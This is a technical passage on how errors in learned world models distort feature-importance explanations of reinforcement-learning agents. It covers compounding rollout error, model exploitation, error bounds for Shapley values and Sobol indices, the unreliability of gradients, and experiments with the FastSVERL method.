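How far the predicted states can drift depends on whether the environment shrinks or stretches differences. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the standard bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest one-step error, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant, the most that the real dynamics can multiply the distance between two states in one step. At each step the existing error grows by at most a factor of $L$ and the model adds at most $\epsilon$, so after $k$ steps

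$$\lVert \hat s_k - s_k \rVert \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives:

| $L$ | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the same formula with $L$ taken from the learned model, which is easier to examine than the real dynamics. Both versions require the one-step error to stay below $\epsilon$ in every state the rollout reaches, including states where there are no data to check it.

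The bound applies to states, and importance values can behave differently. In the two-feature example, the absolute error in feature 1's effect peaks at 0.26 after 13 steps and then shrinks, as expected in a stable system, but the relative error keeps growing. After 50 steps the model gives an effect of 0.077 instead of 0.005, so the ranking is still wrong, though by then neither feature matters much. In an unstable system, the wrong values stay large. If a feature's true effect grows by a factor of 1.10 per step and the model learns 1.15, it predicts an effect of 4.0 instead of 2.6 after ten steps and 1,084 instead of 117 after 50.

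When features influence each other, their errors can grow together even if each error would shrink alone. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives this for models of networks, such as a set of software tools that call one another. These models predict the condition of each component and the connections between components, and errors in either prediction add to errors in the other. Suppose each kind of error shrinks to 0.9 of its size per step, but also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. The combined error can then grow by a factor of $0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1$ per step.

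These are worst cases, and actual errors can be far smaller. Song and Cai estimated an amplification factor for seven kinds of network. The fully connected network had by far the largest factor, about 225, but it had the lowest median prediction error after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. Another kind of network had a factor of only 24, yet all three of its runs diverged. The factor is therefore a poor substitute for running the model and measuring its error.

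Contact between objects causes a different problem, because a tiny error can change what happens next. For example, a ball rolling towards a peg might pass 1 mm to the left of it and continue across a carpet, while the model predicts that the ball passes 1 mm to the right and falls off the table. The carpet's friction strongly affects where the real ball stops but has zero importance in the model's rollout. A gradient calculated along either path would also not show the most important fact, that a small push determines which path the ball takes.

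*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists sharp discontinuities among the reasons that long rollouts are brittle, and notes that no existing remedy eliminates compounding error. Physical contact creates such discontinuities, and it also makes a model harder to learn. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, varied only the stiffness of the contact in a simple simulated system and found that greater stiffness badly degraded training, generalisation and data efficiency. A network that fits smooth functions tends to spread an abrupt impact over a range of positions, so an explanation based on it may give a wall some importance before the robot touches it and too little at the moment of impact. One solution is to build contact into the model, as Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) did in *ContactNets*. They obtained realistic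 impacts from 60 seconds of real data, but the approach requires knowing in advance that contact matters.

Learned models do take wrong branches in practice. Li and colleagues examined a Pong rollout in which the model DIAMOND predicted that the ball would get past the opponent at step 66 and the agent would score. This did not happen in the real game. Replacing only the prediction at step 61 with the real transition restored the real score. In another rollout, a robot dropped a cube and the model LeWM then predicted that the robot picked it up again. Substituting one block of real transitions raised the predicted cost, which measures distance from the goal, from 42 to 418, close to the real cost of 424.

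### Model exploitation

Once the agent chooses actions by their predicted return, the model's errors start to influence where it goes. Suppose 100 plans each have a true return of 5, and the model overestimates half of them by 1 and underestimates the rest by 1. An agent that picks the plan with the highest prediction will always pick one that the model overestimates. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even if the agent has no representation of the error.

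*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. Moving the wall would not change the return predicted by that model, so the wall's position could get an importance value of zero, even though the wall determines the route in the real maze.

Exploiting a learned model tends to lead the agent away from the data the model was fitted to. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a model fitted to one policy's experience is only known to be accurate on average over that experience. In its example, the policy that is best under the model chooses an action that leads to a poorly modelled group of states, and this policy performs worse in the real environment than the one that collected the data. Importance values averaged over its simulated rollouts would give a lot of weight to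 those poorly modelled states.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $\mathcal T$. Two transition models $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

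Two models are exploitable if they disagree about which of two policies is better. The main result covers any set of policies that contains some policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not change this.

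This is less dramatic than it sounds. Two models that rank policies differently already disagree somewhere, and the theorem rules out only the possibility that every disagreement involves a tie. It also doesn't say how large the reversal is or whether training will find it. The paper therefore defines a weaker condition, $\varepsilon$-exploitability, in which both differences in return must exceed $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

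$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. The proof uses the simulation lemma, a standard bound on the error in a policy's return. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A safe horizon of 101 steps requires $\delta = 0.0001$, a model 100 times more accurate. The formula is hard to apply directly because $\delta$ depends on the worst state and action, and the theory covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

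A horizon that is safe for choosing policies can still be too long for importance values. In the two-feature example, actions don't affect the outcome, so every policy has the same return and no policy can exploit the model's errors. The model still reverses the importance ranking after six steps.

The evidence on how often exploitation occurs is mixed. LeWM predicted success in 21 of the 23 failed cube-moving episodes that Li and colleagues examined. Such overestimates are consistent with exploitation but could have other causes. By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link arm swings upright, over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that short predictions and replanning at every step probably prevented exploitation, and cautions that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

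The exploited regions may be repairable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues train the model on pairs of simulated rollouts, labeled by which is more physically realistic, and concentrate on states with high epistemic uncertainty. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when they chose the states uniformly. The labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics, so human labels might work less well. Comparisons also carry little information, since learning a model from scratch took around a million of them to match 1,000 ordinary transitions.

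### Latent errors as a regulariser

Some model error may help the agent. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, studied errors that the encoder introduces into the latent state. They distinguished errors with zero drift, which are random with no consistent direction, from errors with non-zero drift, which are systematic.

For small zero-drift errors, the expected training loss equals the error-free loss plus extra terms, one of which depends on the curvature of the loss. When the loss is convex, this term penalises sharp curvature, so training favours solutions where a small disturbance makes little difference. The term therefore acts as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Systematic errors add a bias that can cancel this benefit.

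Their evidence for the benefit is fairly indirect. They varied the batch size, the number of examples in each training update, because smaller batches produce noisier updates. On rotated or partly masked images, batches of 32 gave more reward than batches of 8, 16 or 64 in five of six conditions. A moderate amount of error seems to have helped, but batch size also affects training in other ways.

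Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the model's Jacobian to limit how much each step can amplify systematic errors. They tested this by adding systematic errors to the latent state during training. On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent with the penalty reached a reward of 959 after 2 million steps, while the one without it reached 33. But when they reduced gravity from 9.8 to 6, the same kind of robot earned less with the penalty (753) than without it (875).

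For explanations, the finding implies that an inaccurate latent state doesn't prove the policy is bad. It doesn't imply that importance values from the model itself become more accurate, because Fang and colleagues measured rewards, which are weak evidence that a model is accurate.

The Jacobian penalty could even make importance values less accurate, because it shrinks the derivatives they depend on. If it led the model to learn a decay factor of 0.85 instead of the true 0.90, predictions would be steadier, but the ten-step effect would fall from 0.349 to 0.197. Random errors in the decay factor can also bias the ten-step effect, even if they average to zero. If half of all training runs learned 0.85 and half learned 0.95, the average factor would be correct, but the average ten-step effect would be 0.398, which is 14% too high.

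### Choosing the rollout length

The simplest remedy is to simulate fewer steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives compounding error as the reason many practical methods use short rollouts. In the two-feature example, stopping after five steps keeps the ranking correct, but the importance scores then measure only effects within those five steps. A feature whose effect appears only at step 8 would get an importance of zero.

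To include later rewards, agents usually add a learned value function at the end of a short rollout:

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H v(\hat s_H)$$

Ending a simulated rollout early and estimating the remaining return with a value function replaces some of the model's error with the value function's. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) measured this trade-off on a simple linear system where the exact gradient of the return is known. As the rollout grew longer, the gradient error first fell, because the estimate depended less on the value function, and then rose as the model's errors accumulated.

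Importance values should follow a similar pattern. Take feature 1 again, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a true importance of 6.90 for the return. Suppose the value function's slope is 20% too small and the model's decay factor is still 0.95.

| Model steps before the value function | Importance of feature 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.52 |
| 3 | 6.77 |
| 5 | 7.42 |
| 10 | 8.56 |
| No value function | 10.26 |

Three steps work best here partly because the two errors happen to have opposite signs. If the value function's slope were 20% too large instead, every additional step would make the result worse. No single number of steps is right for all models, or even for all features of one model.

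A reasonable way to choose the rollout length is to run the intervention-response test over 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps and keep the longest rollout with an acceptable error. The baseline pendulum model described earlier would already fail at five steps, since it did no better than predicting no response. A large change in the importance value between neighbouring lengths is also a warning sign, and checking for it doesn't require access to the environment.

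Starting each rollout from a recorded state also limits how much error builds up. Twenty rollouts of five steps can replace one simulation of 100 steps, so that no prediction is more than five steps from real data. The average then covers many real situations. But short rollouts can't show how a change at the first step affects the hundredth, and the recorded states may come from an older policy.

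### Multi-step training

Another approach is to train the model on the long predictions it will have to make. A direct multi-step model predicts, for example, the state ten steps ahead in a single prediction, so errors don't compound through repeated predictions. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compared this with repeated one-step predictions for linear systems. They also tested a compromise, a one-step model trained to minimise its error over several steps.

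When the model could observe the full state and had plenty of data, the ordinary one-step model had the lowest error. A direct model needs more data because it has to learn separate coefficients for every future step. Direct prediction could be much better when part of the state was hidden or the sensors were noisy.

A model that predicts ten steps ahead directly can give very different importance values from a one-step model applied ten times. Suppose a feature decays by a factor of 0.90 at each step, but sensor noise makes up 20% of the variance in its readings. A regression of each reading on the previous one then gives 0.72 instead of 0.90, because the noise weakens the relationship. Raising 0.72 to the tenth power gives a ten-step effect of 0.037. A regression of each reading on the one ten steps earlier is affected by the noise only once and gives 0.279, much closer to the true 0.349.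 But the direct model does not show how the effect came about, so it can't be combined with the causal links between steps.

Larger models can predict a whole sequence of future steps at once. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with one such model, a diffusion model, and reports that it avoids the severe compounding errors of one-step models. Training can also target errors in the model's derivatives. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) added a penalty for these errors and found that a simulated walker learned faster. To estimate the real derivatives, the method had to search for similar states in past experience, which took so much computation that the paper left the penalty out of its main experiments. The penalty may be worth the extra computation for someone who needs accurate importance values.

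### Replacing simulated states with recorded ones

Even a long calculation can avoid using predicted states. In *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025) trained robots with states from an accurate simulator and derivatives from a learned model. Each Jacobian in the product is still the model's estimate, but it is evaluated at a state that the simulator reached.

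They compared this with an otherwise identical method that also took its states from the learned model. Using the simulator's states nearly doubled final performance on average. In simulators that could supply exact derivatives, it also brought the direction of the gradients closer to that of the exact gradient. These gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters, not state features, but they contain the same products of Jacobians, so the benefit should carry over to gradient-based importance.

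Recorded trajectories can serve the same purpose when there is no simulator. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) corrects a model with data from the current policy, which greatly reduced gradient errors in a small linear example. The paper notes that the sign of the gradient matters most for improving a policy. Accurate importance values also depend on the gradient's size.

Using recorded states does not correct a wrong slope, however. In the two-feature example, the model's decay factor is 0.95 at every state, so the ten-step importance of feature 1 would still be 0.599. Recorded states also help only when the change to a feature is small, because a large change takes the rollout off the recorded path.

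## Bounding the error in an importance value

A bound on the model's error sometimes gives a bound on the error in an importance value. Such bounds exist for Shapley values and Sobol indices, but not for gradients. They describe the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller, and they can be too loose to use for tasks with long horizons.

### The simulation lemma

The starting point is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the value of one fixed policy in the real environment with the value of the same policy in the model. It needs two measures of model error:

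- $e_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action.
- $e_P$ is the largest total-variation error in the predicted transitions for any state and action. The total variation between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If an action really succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise fails, and the model says 0.89, the error is 0.01.

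If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the error in the value of any state is at most

$$\frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof is short. Let $D$ be the largest value error in any state. A state's value is the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, so its error has three parts. The reward is off by at most $e_R$. The model sends up to $e_P$ of the probability to the wrong next states, and because values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, this adds at most $\gamma e_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Finally, the values of the next states are themselves off by up to $D$, which adds $\gamma D$. Therefore

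$$D \le e_R + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the lemma multiplies the transition error by the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, so reward errors are much less serious. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, a reward error of 0.01 changes a value by at most 1, but the bound for a transition error of 0.01 is 99.

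Part of that 99 comes from the proof and not from the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual argument lets the model misplace a further $e_P$ of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They instead track how much probability the real and modelled state distributions still share. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-e_P)^t$, which for $R_{\max} = 1$ leads to a smaller bound:

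$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}$$

This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches it. An agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward and remaining there. If that chance is 1% and $\gamma = 0.99$, the real value is 100 and the model's is 50.3, so misplacing 1% of the probability at each step can remove about half of the return.

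Because the bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) aims to improve how models are trained instead of looking for a better proof. It also writes the value error as a discounted sum of one-step errors along a trajectory in the real environment. Model errors in states that the policy never reaches from a starting point therefore do not affect the estimated value of that starting point. This is why the faulty gridworld model predicted the correct return from the bottom-left square.

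The lemma works badly for continuous states. If a robot really moves to 1 m and a deterministic model predicts 1.001 m, the model has put all the probability on the wrong state, so $e_P = 1$. A bound based on distance, like the earlier one for rollouts, is more useful here. Let $\eta$ be the largest one-step error in the predicted state, $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics under the policy, and $K$ the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. For deterministic dynamics and a known reward function, adding up the rollout errors over all future steps gives a value error of at most

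$$\frac{\gamma K \eta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

as long as $\gamma L < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this is 0.47 for $L = 0.9$, 0.9 for $L = 1$, and 9 for $L = 1.1$. Once $L$ reaches about 1.11, the formula gives no bound at all.

### From state values to Shapley values

Suppose every characteristic value calculated with the model is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the differences $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$. Each difference involves two characteristic values, so it can be off by at most $2\varepsilon$. Because the weights add up to 1, the Shapley value can also be off by at most $2\varepsilon$.

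The simulation lemma can give a value for $\varepsilon$. For prediction values, each characteristic value is an average of state values, so if every state value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the average is too. For outcome values, each characteristic value is the return of a slightly different policy, and the same bound applies because the lemma holds for every policy. Both bounds require the averaging probabilities to be correct.

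The table shows the results for $e_R = 0$, $e_P = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Value error, simulation lemma | Shapley error, simulation lemma | Shapley error, Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 198 | 99.5 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is loose but usable. If the model gives a feature a Shapley value of 3, the true value is between 1.2 and 4.8, so the feature must raise the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the simulation lemma's bound is useless, because the true Shapley value and the model's both lie between −100 and 100 and so can never differ by more than 200. Lobel and Parr's bound is half as large but hardly more helpful. At this discount factor, $e_P$ would have to be about 0.00005 for the simulation lemma to guarantee an error of at most 1.

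An importance value can be wrong by almost $2\varepsilon$. Suppose a single feature has 100 equally likely values, and the model overestimates the return by $\varepsilon$ for the value being explained and underestimates it by $\varepsilon$ for the other 99. The average return is then $0.98\varepsilon$ too low, and the feature's importance is $1.98\varepsilon$ too high. Most model errors change importance values by much less. The faulty gridworld model had a value error of 1 in one square, so the bound is 2, but the Shapley values were off by only 0.375 and 0.125.

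The bound is tighter if the model's errors in the characteristic values are similar, because a constant error cancels when one characteristic value is subtracted from another. If all these errors lie between $a$ and $b$, every Shapley value is within $b - a$ of its true value. For example, if a model overestimates every characteristic value by 3 to 4, its Shapley values are off by at most 1.

The difference between two Shapley values can also be off by at most $2\varepsilon$, not the $4\varepsilon$ obtained by adding their separate bounds. Subsets that contain both features or neither cancel out, leaving a weighted average of $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\})$ whose weights again add up to 1. The order of two signed Shapley values is therefore certain once they differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. This does not always extend to rankings by absolute size, because the two values may have opposite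 signs.

In practice, nobody knows the largest transition error over all states and actions. If real trials are possible, it is probably better to run the policy from a sample of states and compare the average returns with the predicted ones. This measures the value errors directly, but only for the states tried. Outcome values also need trials in which the agent acts without some of its features. The survey gives a second version of the lemma, with one term for the model's error and another for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. The second term can be large for outcome values because withholding features changes how the agent acts.

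### Errors in the states used for averaging

Shapley values can be wrong even if the model predicts every return perfectly, because the state probabilities used for averaging may also come from the model.

Suppose all the predicted returns in the gridworld are correct, with 9 for the top squares and 8 for the bottom ones. The agent is really equally likely to be in any of the four squares, but the model's rollouts put it in the bottom row 75% of the time when it is in the left column and 25% of the time when it is in the right column. The two columns are still equally likely. For the bottom-left square, the average return given only the column is then $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 9 = 8.25$ instead of 8.5. The column's Shapley value becomes $\tfrac12[(8.25 - 8.5) + (8 - 8)] = -0.125$ instead of 0, and the row's becomes $-0.375$ instead of $-0.5$. The column gets some of the row's credit because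 the model's rollouts wrongly correlate the two features.

To include this kind of error in the bound, let $d$ be the total-variation error in the probabilities of states given the known features, and let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest predicted values. Each characteristic value is then within $\varepsilon + dB$ of the truth, and each Shapley value is within $2(\varepsilon + dB)$. In this example, $\varepsilon = 0$, $d$ is at most 0.25 and $B = 1$, so the bound for Shapley values is 0.5. The actual errors are 0.125.

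Long rollouts can make $d$ large. If $e_P = 0.01$, Lobel and Parr's result guarantees that the real and modelled distributions share 90% of their probability after 10 steps, but only 61% after 50. Considering only states with a particular feature value can make the error even larger. If the overall probabilities have an error of 0.01, the error among states with a feature value that occurs 5% of the time can be as large as 0.2.

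Behaviour values do not use predicted returns, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 and only the error in the state probabilities remains. Outcome values can have both kinds of error.

### How the method of removing features affects the bound

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a more general result for supervised learning. It applies to methods that measure importance by removing features from the input, including Shapley values. If $f$ and $f'$ are two models with $d$ input features, the importance values $\phi$ for an input $x$ satisfy

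$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\lVert f - f' \rVert$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all $d$ values. The right side contains the largest difference between the two models' predictions. For Shapley values this agrees with the earlier result, since $d$ changes of up to $2\varepsilon$ each combine to at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. The bound applies to an agent when $f$ is the true return from each state and $f'$ is the predicted return.

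The method of removing features determines the inputs on which the two models have to agree. If missing features get fixed baseline values, or values drawn independently of the known features (the marginal approach), the largest difference between the models is taken over all conceivable inputs. Under the conditional approach, it is taken only over inputs that can occur.

This matters a lot for a learned environment model because it has no data on impossible states. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, and the model's predictions are within 0.1 of the truth for every state that can occur. Conditional Shapley values are then off by at most 0.2. Now suppose the marginal approach creates impossible states up to 30% of the time. The model could be off by as much as 10 in those states, so a characteristic value could be off by $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 3.07$ and a Shapley value by 6.14.

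Lin and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that were nearly identical on realistic data. As the theorem suggests, switching classifiers changed conditional importance values less than baseline or marginal ones. They also describe earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their use of sensitive features from Shapley-based explanations, but conditional removal revealed that use.

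The conditional approach is not always safer, though. The theorem assumes that the removal distribution is exactly right, and Lin and colleagues say that conditional distributions are harder to estimate than the alternatives. The choice depends partly on whether one trusts the model's predictions for impossible states more than its estimates of how features vary together. Someone with plenty of recorded states from the current policy can probably estimate the conditional distribution well enough, at least for common feature values.

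Lin and colleagues have a similar theorem for errors in the input, which applies when the state being explained is itself a prediction, such as the end of a rollout. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a shift of size $r$ in the input changes the combined importance values by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\,r$ under the baseline and marginal approaches. The bound for the conditional approach is larger unless the features are independent, because changing the known features also changes the distribution of the missing ones.

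Switching from Shapley values to another removal-based method may not help. Leave-one-out importance, which removes one feature at a time, has the same factor of $2\sqrt{d}$, as do Banzhaf values, which give every subset equal weight. The factors differ if the error is measured by its combined size over all subsets instead of its largest value. With eight features, they are then 3 for leave-one-out, 0.5 for Shapley values and 0.125 for Banzhaf values. But Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the total being explained. Lin and colleagues also warn that their bounds are often far larger than the changes they observed.

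### Sobol indices from an approximate model

For Sobol indices, an average error is enough. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, studies what happens when someone replaces an expensive computer model with a cheap approximation and calculates the indices from that. The main theorem applies to any approximation $\hat f$ of a function $f$. It uses the relative error

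$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - \hat f)^2\bigr]}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}$$

which is the share of the standard deviation that the approximation leaves unexplained. Every Sobol index, first-order or total, is then within $\mathcal{E}$ of its true value.

Because the bound uses the standard deviation, a model has to be very accurate for the bound to be tight. A model that explains 99% of the variance still leaves 10% of the standard deviation unexplained, so an index could be off by as much as 0.1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the model would have to explain 99.99% of the variance. The bound is much tighter for features that have no effect. If the true index is 0, the calculated one is at most $\mathcal{E}^2$, which is 0.01 for the model that explains 99% of the variance.

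This means that a feature with a total index above $\mathcal{E}^2$ must really have some effect. Panin's practical version calculates $\mathcal{E}$ with the larger of the two functions' standard deviations. In the faulty gridworld model, the mean squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the predicted returns is 0.6875, so $\mathcal{E}^2 = 0.36$. The row's total index of 0.91 is well above this threshold, and the row does matter. The column's is 0.18, so the test correctly does not identify the column as having an effect.

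Panin suggests estimating the error from held-out data. This is far more practical than finding the worst error over all states, but several things can go wrong when the function is an agent's return:

- The relevant error is in the predicted return. A model that explains 99% of the variance in the next state may explain much less of the variance in returns.
- Real returns are often random. Comparing predictions with single returns counts that randomness as model error, so several trials from each state may be needed.
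- The test states should have the same distribution as the states in the analysis. If the analysis gives some states 25 times as much weight as the test data do, the bound can grow by a factor of 5.
- Like the standard Sobol decomposition, the theorem assumes that features vary independently.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction, so correct indices are no evidence that a model is accurate. If $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $\sin(2\pi x)$ both have a Sobol index of 1 for $x$, although they are very different.

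### Intervals from certified errors

A model with a guaranteed limit on its error at each input can give an interval for a sensitivity index instead of a single number. Janon, Nodet and Prieur (2011), in *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels*, do this for simulations of physical equations. Their approximate model solves a much smaller version of the equation. They then substitute its solution into the full equation and use the mismatch to calculate a certified limit on the error for each input.

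The Sobol index of a feature can be estimated by running the approximate model on many pairs of inputs that share that feature's value but have independent values for the others. The estimate is the slope of a regression line between the paired outputs. If each true output lies within a known distance of the approximate one, lower and upper limits for the slope can be calculated. Recalculating both limits on many random resamples of the pairs extends the interval to cover the error from using a finite sample.

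A test on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, used two uncertain inputs and gave intervals of 0.066 to 0.094 for the fluid's viscosity and 0.914 to 0.926 for a parameter of its initial state. The true indices, estimated from four million runs of the full simulation, are about 0.082 and 0.918, so both fall inside their intervals. The approximate model took 52 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for an equally precise estimate from the full one. If the certified errors are too large, the method may give no interval.

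A learned world model usually has no certified error bound. Researchers often learn a model because they don't know the environment's equations, so they can't check its predictions by substituting them into those equations. The method of Janon and colleagues could work when the world model is a fast approximation of a known simulator and someone can prove a bound on its error. If the bound were only estimated, the interval would be only as reliable as that estimate.

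### Why gradients have no such guarantee

In the earlier example, a small ripple of $0.01\sin(100s)$ in the model's predictions caused slope errors of up to 1. If the model instead adds $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to the true function, the prediction error is still at most 0.01, but the derivative of the added term is $10\cos(1000x)$, so the slope can be off by as much as 10. If the true slope is 1, the model's slope varies between −9 and 11, and can go from one extreme to the other when $x$ changes by about 0.003. Replacing 1000 with a larger number increases the slope error without increasing the largest prediction error, so a limit on the prediction error alone cannot limit the error in a gradient.

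Averaging saliency over many states does not necessarily remove the error. If the true slope is 0 everywhere, the feature has no effect, but the added term gives it an average absolute slope of about 6.4. This could make an irrelevant feature look like the most important one. The same term can change a Shapley value by at most 0.02, provided the state probabilities are correct.

Few trained networks will contain such a regular ripple, but their gradients can be just as unreliable. Lin and colleagues report that researchers have manipulated neural networks to produce the gradient-based explanations they wanted. One explanation is that a network's gradients are underdetermined, so researchers have a lot of freedom to change them.

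Changing the feature by a larger amount restores the bound on the error in its importance value. If every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the measured effect of changing $x$ by $\delta$ is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. Perturbation saliency divides this effect by $\delta$, so it is off by at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.2.

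It is even possible to bound the error in the true slope if the real function is smooth enough. Suppose its second derivative is never larger than $M$. The effect of a change of $\delta$, divided by $\delta$, then differs from the true slope by at most $M\delta/2$. Together with the model's error, the total is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta} + \frac{M\delta}{2}$$

The best choice is $\delta = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon/M}$, which gives an error of at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the best change is 0.2 and the slope is off by at most 0.2, no matter how jagged the model is. The method fails near contact between objects because no such $M$ exists there.

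### Errors passed between learned networks

All of these bounds allow for the worst case. Beechey and Şimşek measured how errors actually pass from one stage of a calculation to the next in FastSVERL, their neural-network method. They used real transitions from the games, so the errors are in the explanation's own networks and not in a world model.

Their code-breaking game with 53 states is a small version of Mastermind. The hidden code has two letters, each either A or B, and the agent has two guesses. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. The state records two letters and two clues for each guess, so it has eight features.

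Explaining outcomes takes three networks in sequence. The first estimates how the agent acts when some features are hidden, the second uses this to estimate the return, and the third turns those estimates into Shapley values. The second and third lost accuracy when they received approximate inputs. Beechey and Şimşek found the same pattern for behaviour and prediction values in a version of the game with over 100,000 states.

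The mean squared errors in the small game are all below 0.01, but this still allows a typical error of almost 0.1, or nearly 10 percentage points for a behaviour value. A feature with a behaviour value of 0.05 might therefore not matter at all.

The experiments also included versions of Mastermind with up to 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Training was stable, but nobody could check the accuracy of the results. A low training loss for the last network means that it reproduces Shapley values for the earlier network's estimates, and those estimates may be wrong.

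#### Data from earlier policies

Another experiment measured the effect of using the wrong states for averaging. Beechey and Şimşek trained the network for behaviour on data from three sources:

- New experience from the final policy gave the lowest error.
- Old experience from the agent's training gave the highest error, because much of it came from earlier policies that visited different states.
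- The same old experience with importance sampling was in between.

Importance sampling gives more weight to experience that resembles what the current policy would produce. Here the weight is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. This is only an approximation because it ignores how often each policy visits the state, which depends on all the earlier actions. Reweighting also cannot add states missing from the old data.

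In a small gridworld, the raw weights gave worse results than no weighting, but dividing them by their sum within each training batch gave the best results from old data. Limiting extreme weights, a common way to reduce noise, made the estimates less accurate.

Explanations can also lag behind an agent's policy during training. When the networks that estimate prediction values received one or two updates for each update of the agent, their error rose sharply as the policy improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

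#### Leaving out the intermediate network

The simplest way to stop one network's errors from reaching the next is to remove the first network. Beechey and Şimşek do this by sampling. Whenever training needs a characteristic value for a subset of features, they pick one random state that matches the current state on those features and use the policy's action probability there. A single sample is a very noisy estimate, but the noise averages out because the training loss is a squared error. They prove that the method gives the exact Shapley values if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution.

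For behaviour values in the small Mastermind game, the single-sample method was as accurate as training with exact characteristic values. It finished before the standard method had begun to train its Shapley network, and halved the total training time. It saved little time for outcome values, because most of the computation there goes into estimating returns.

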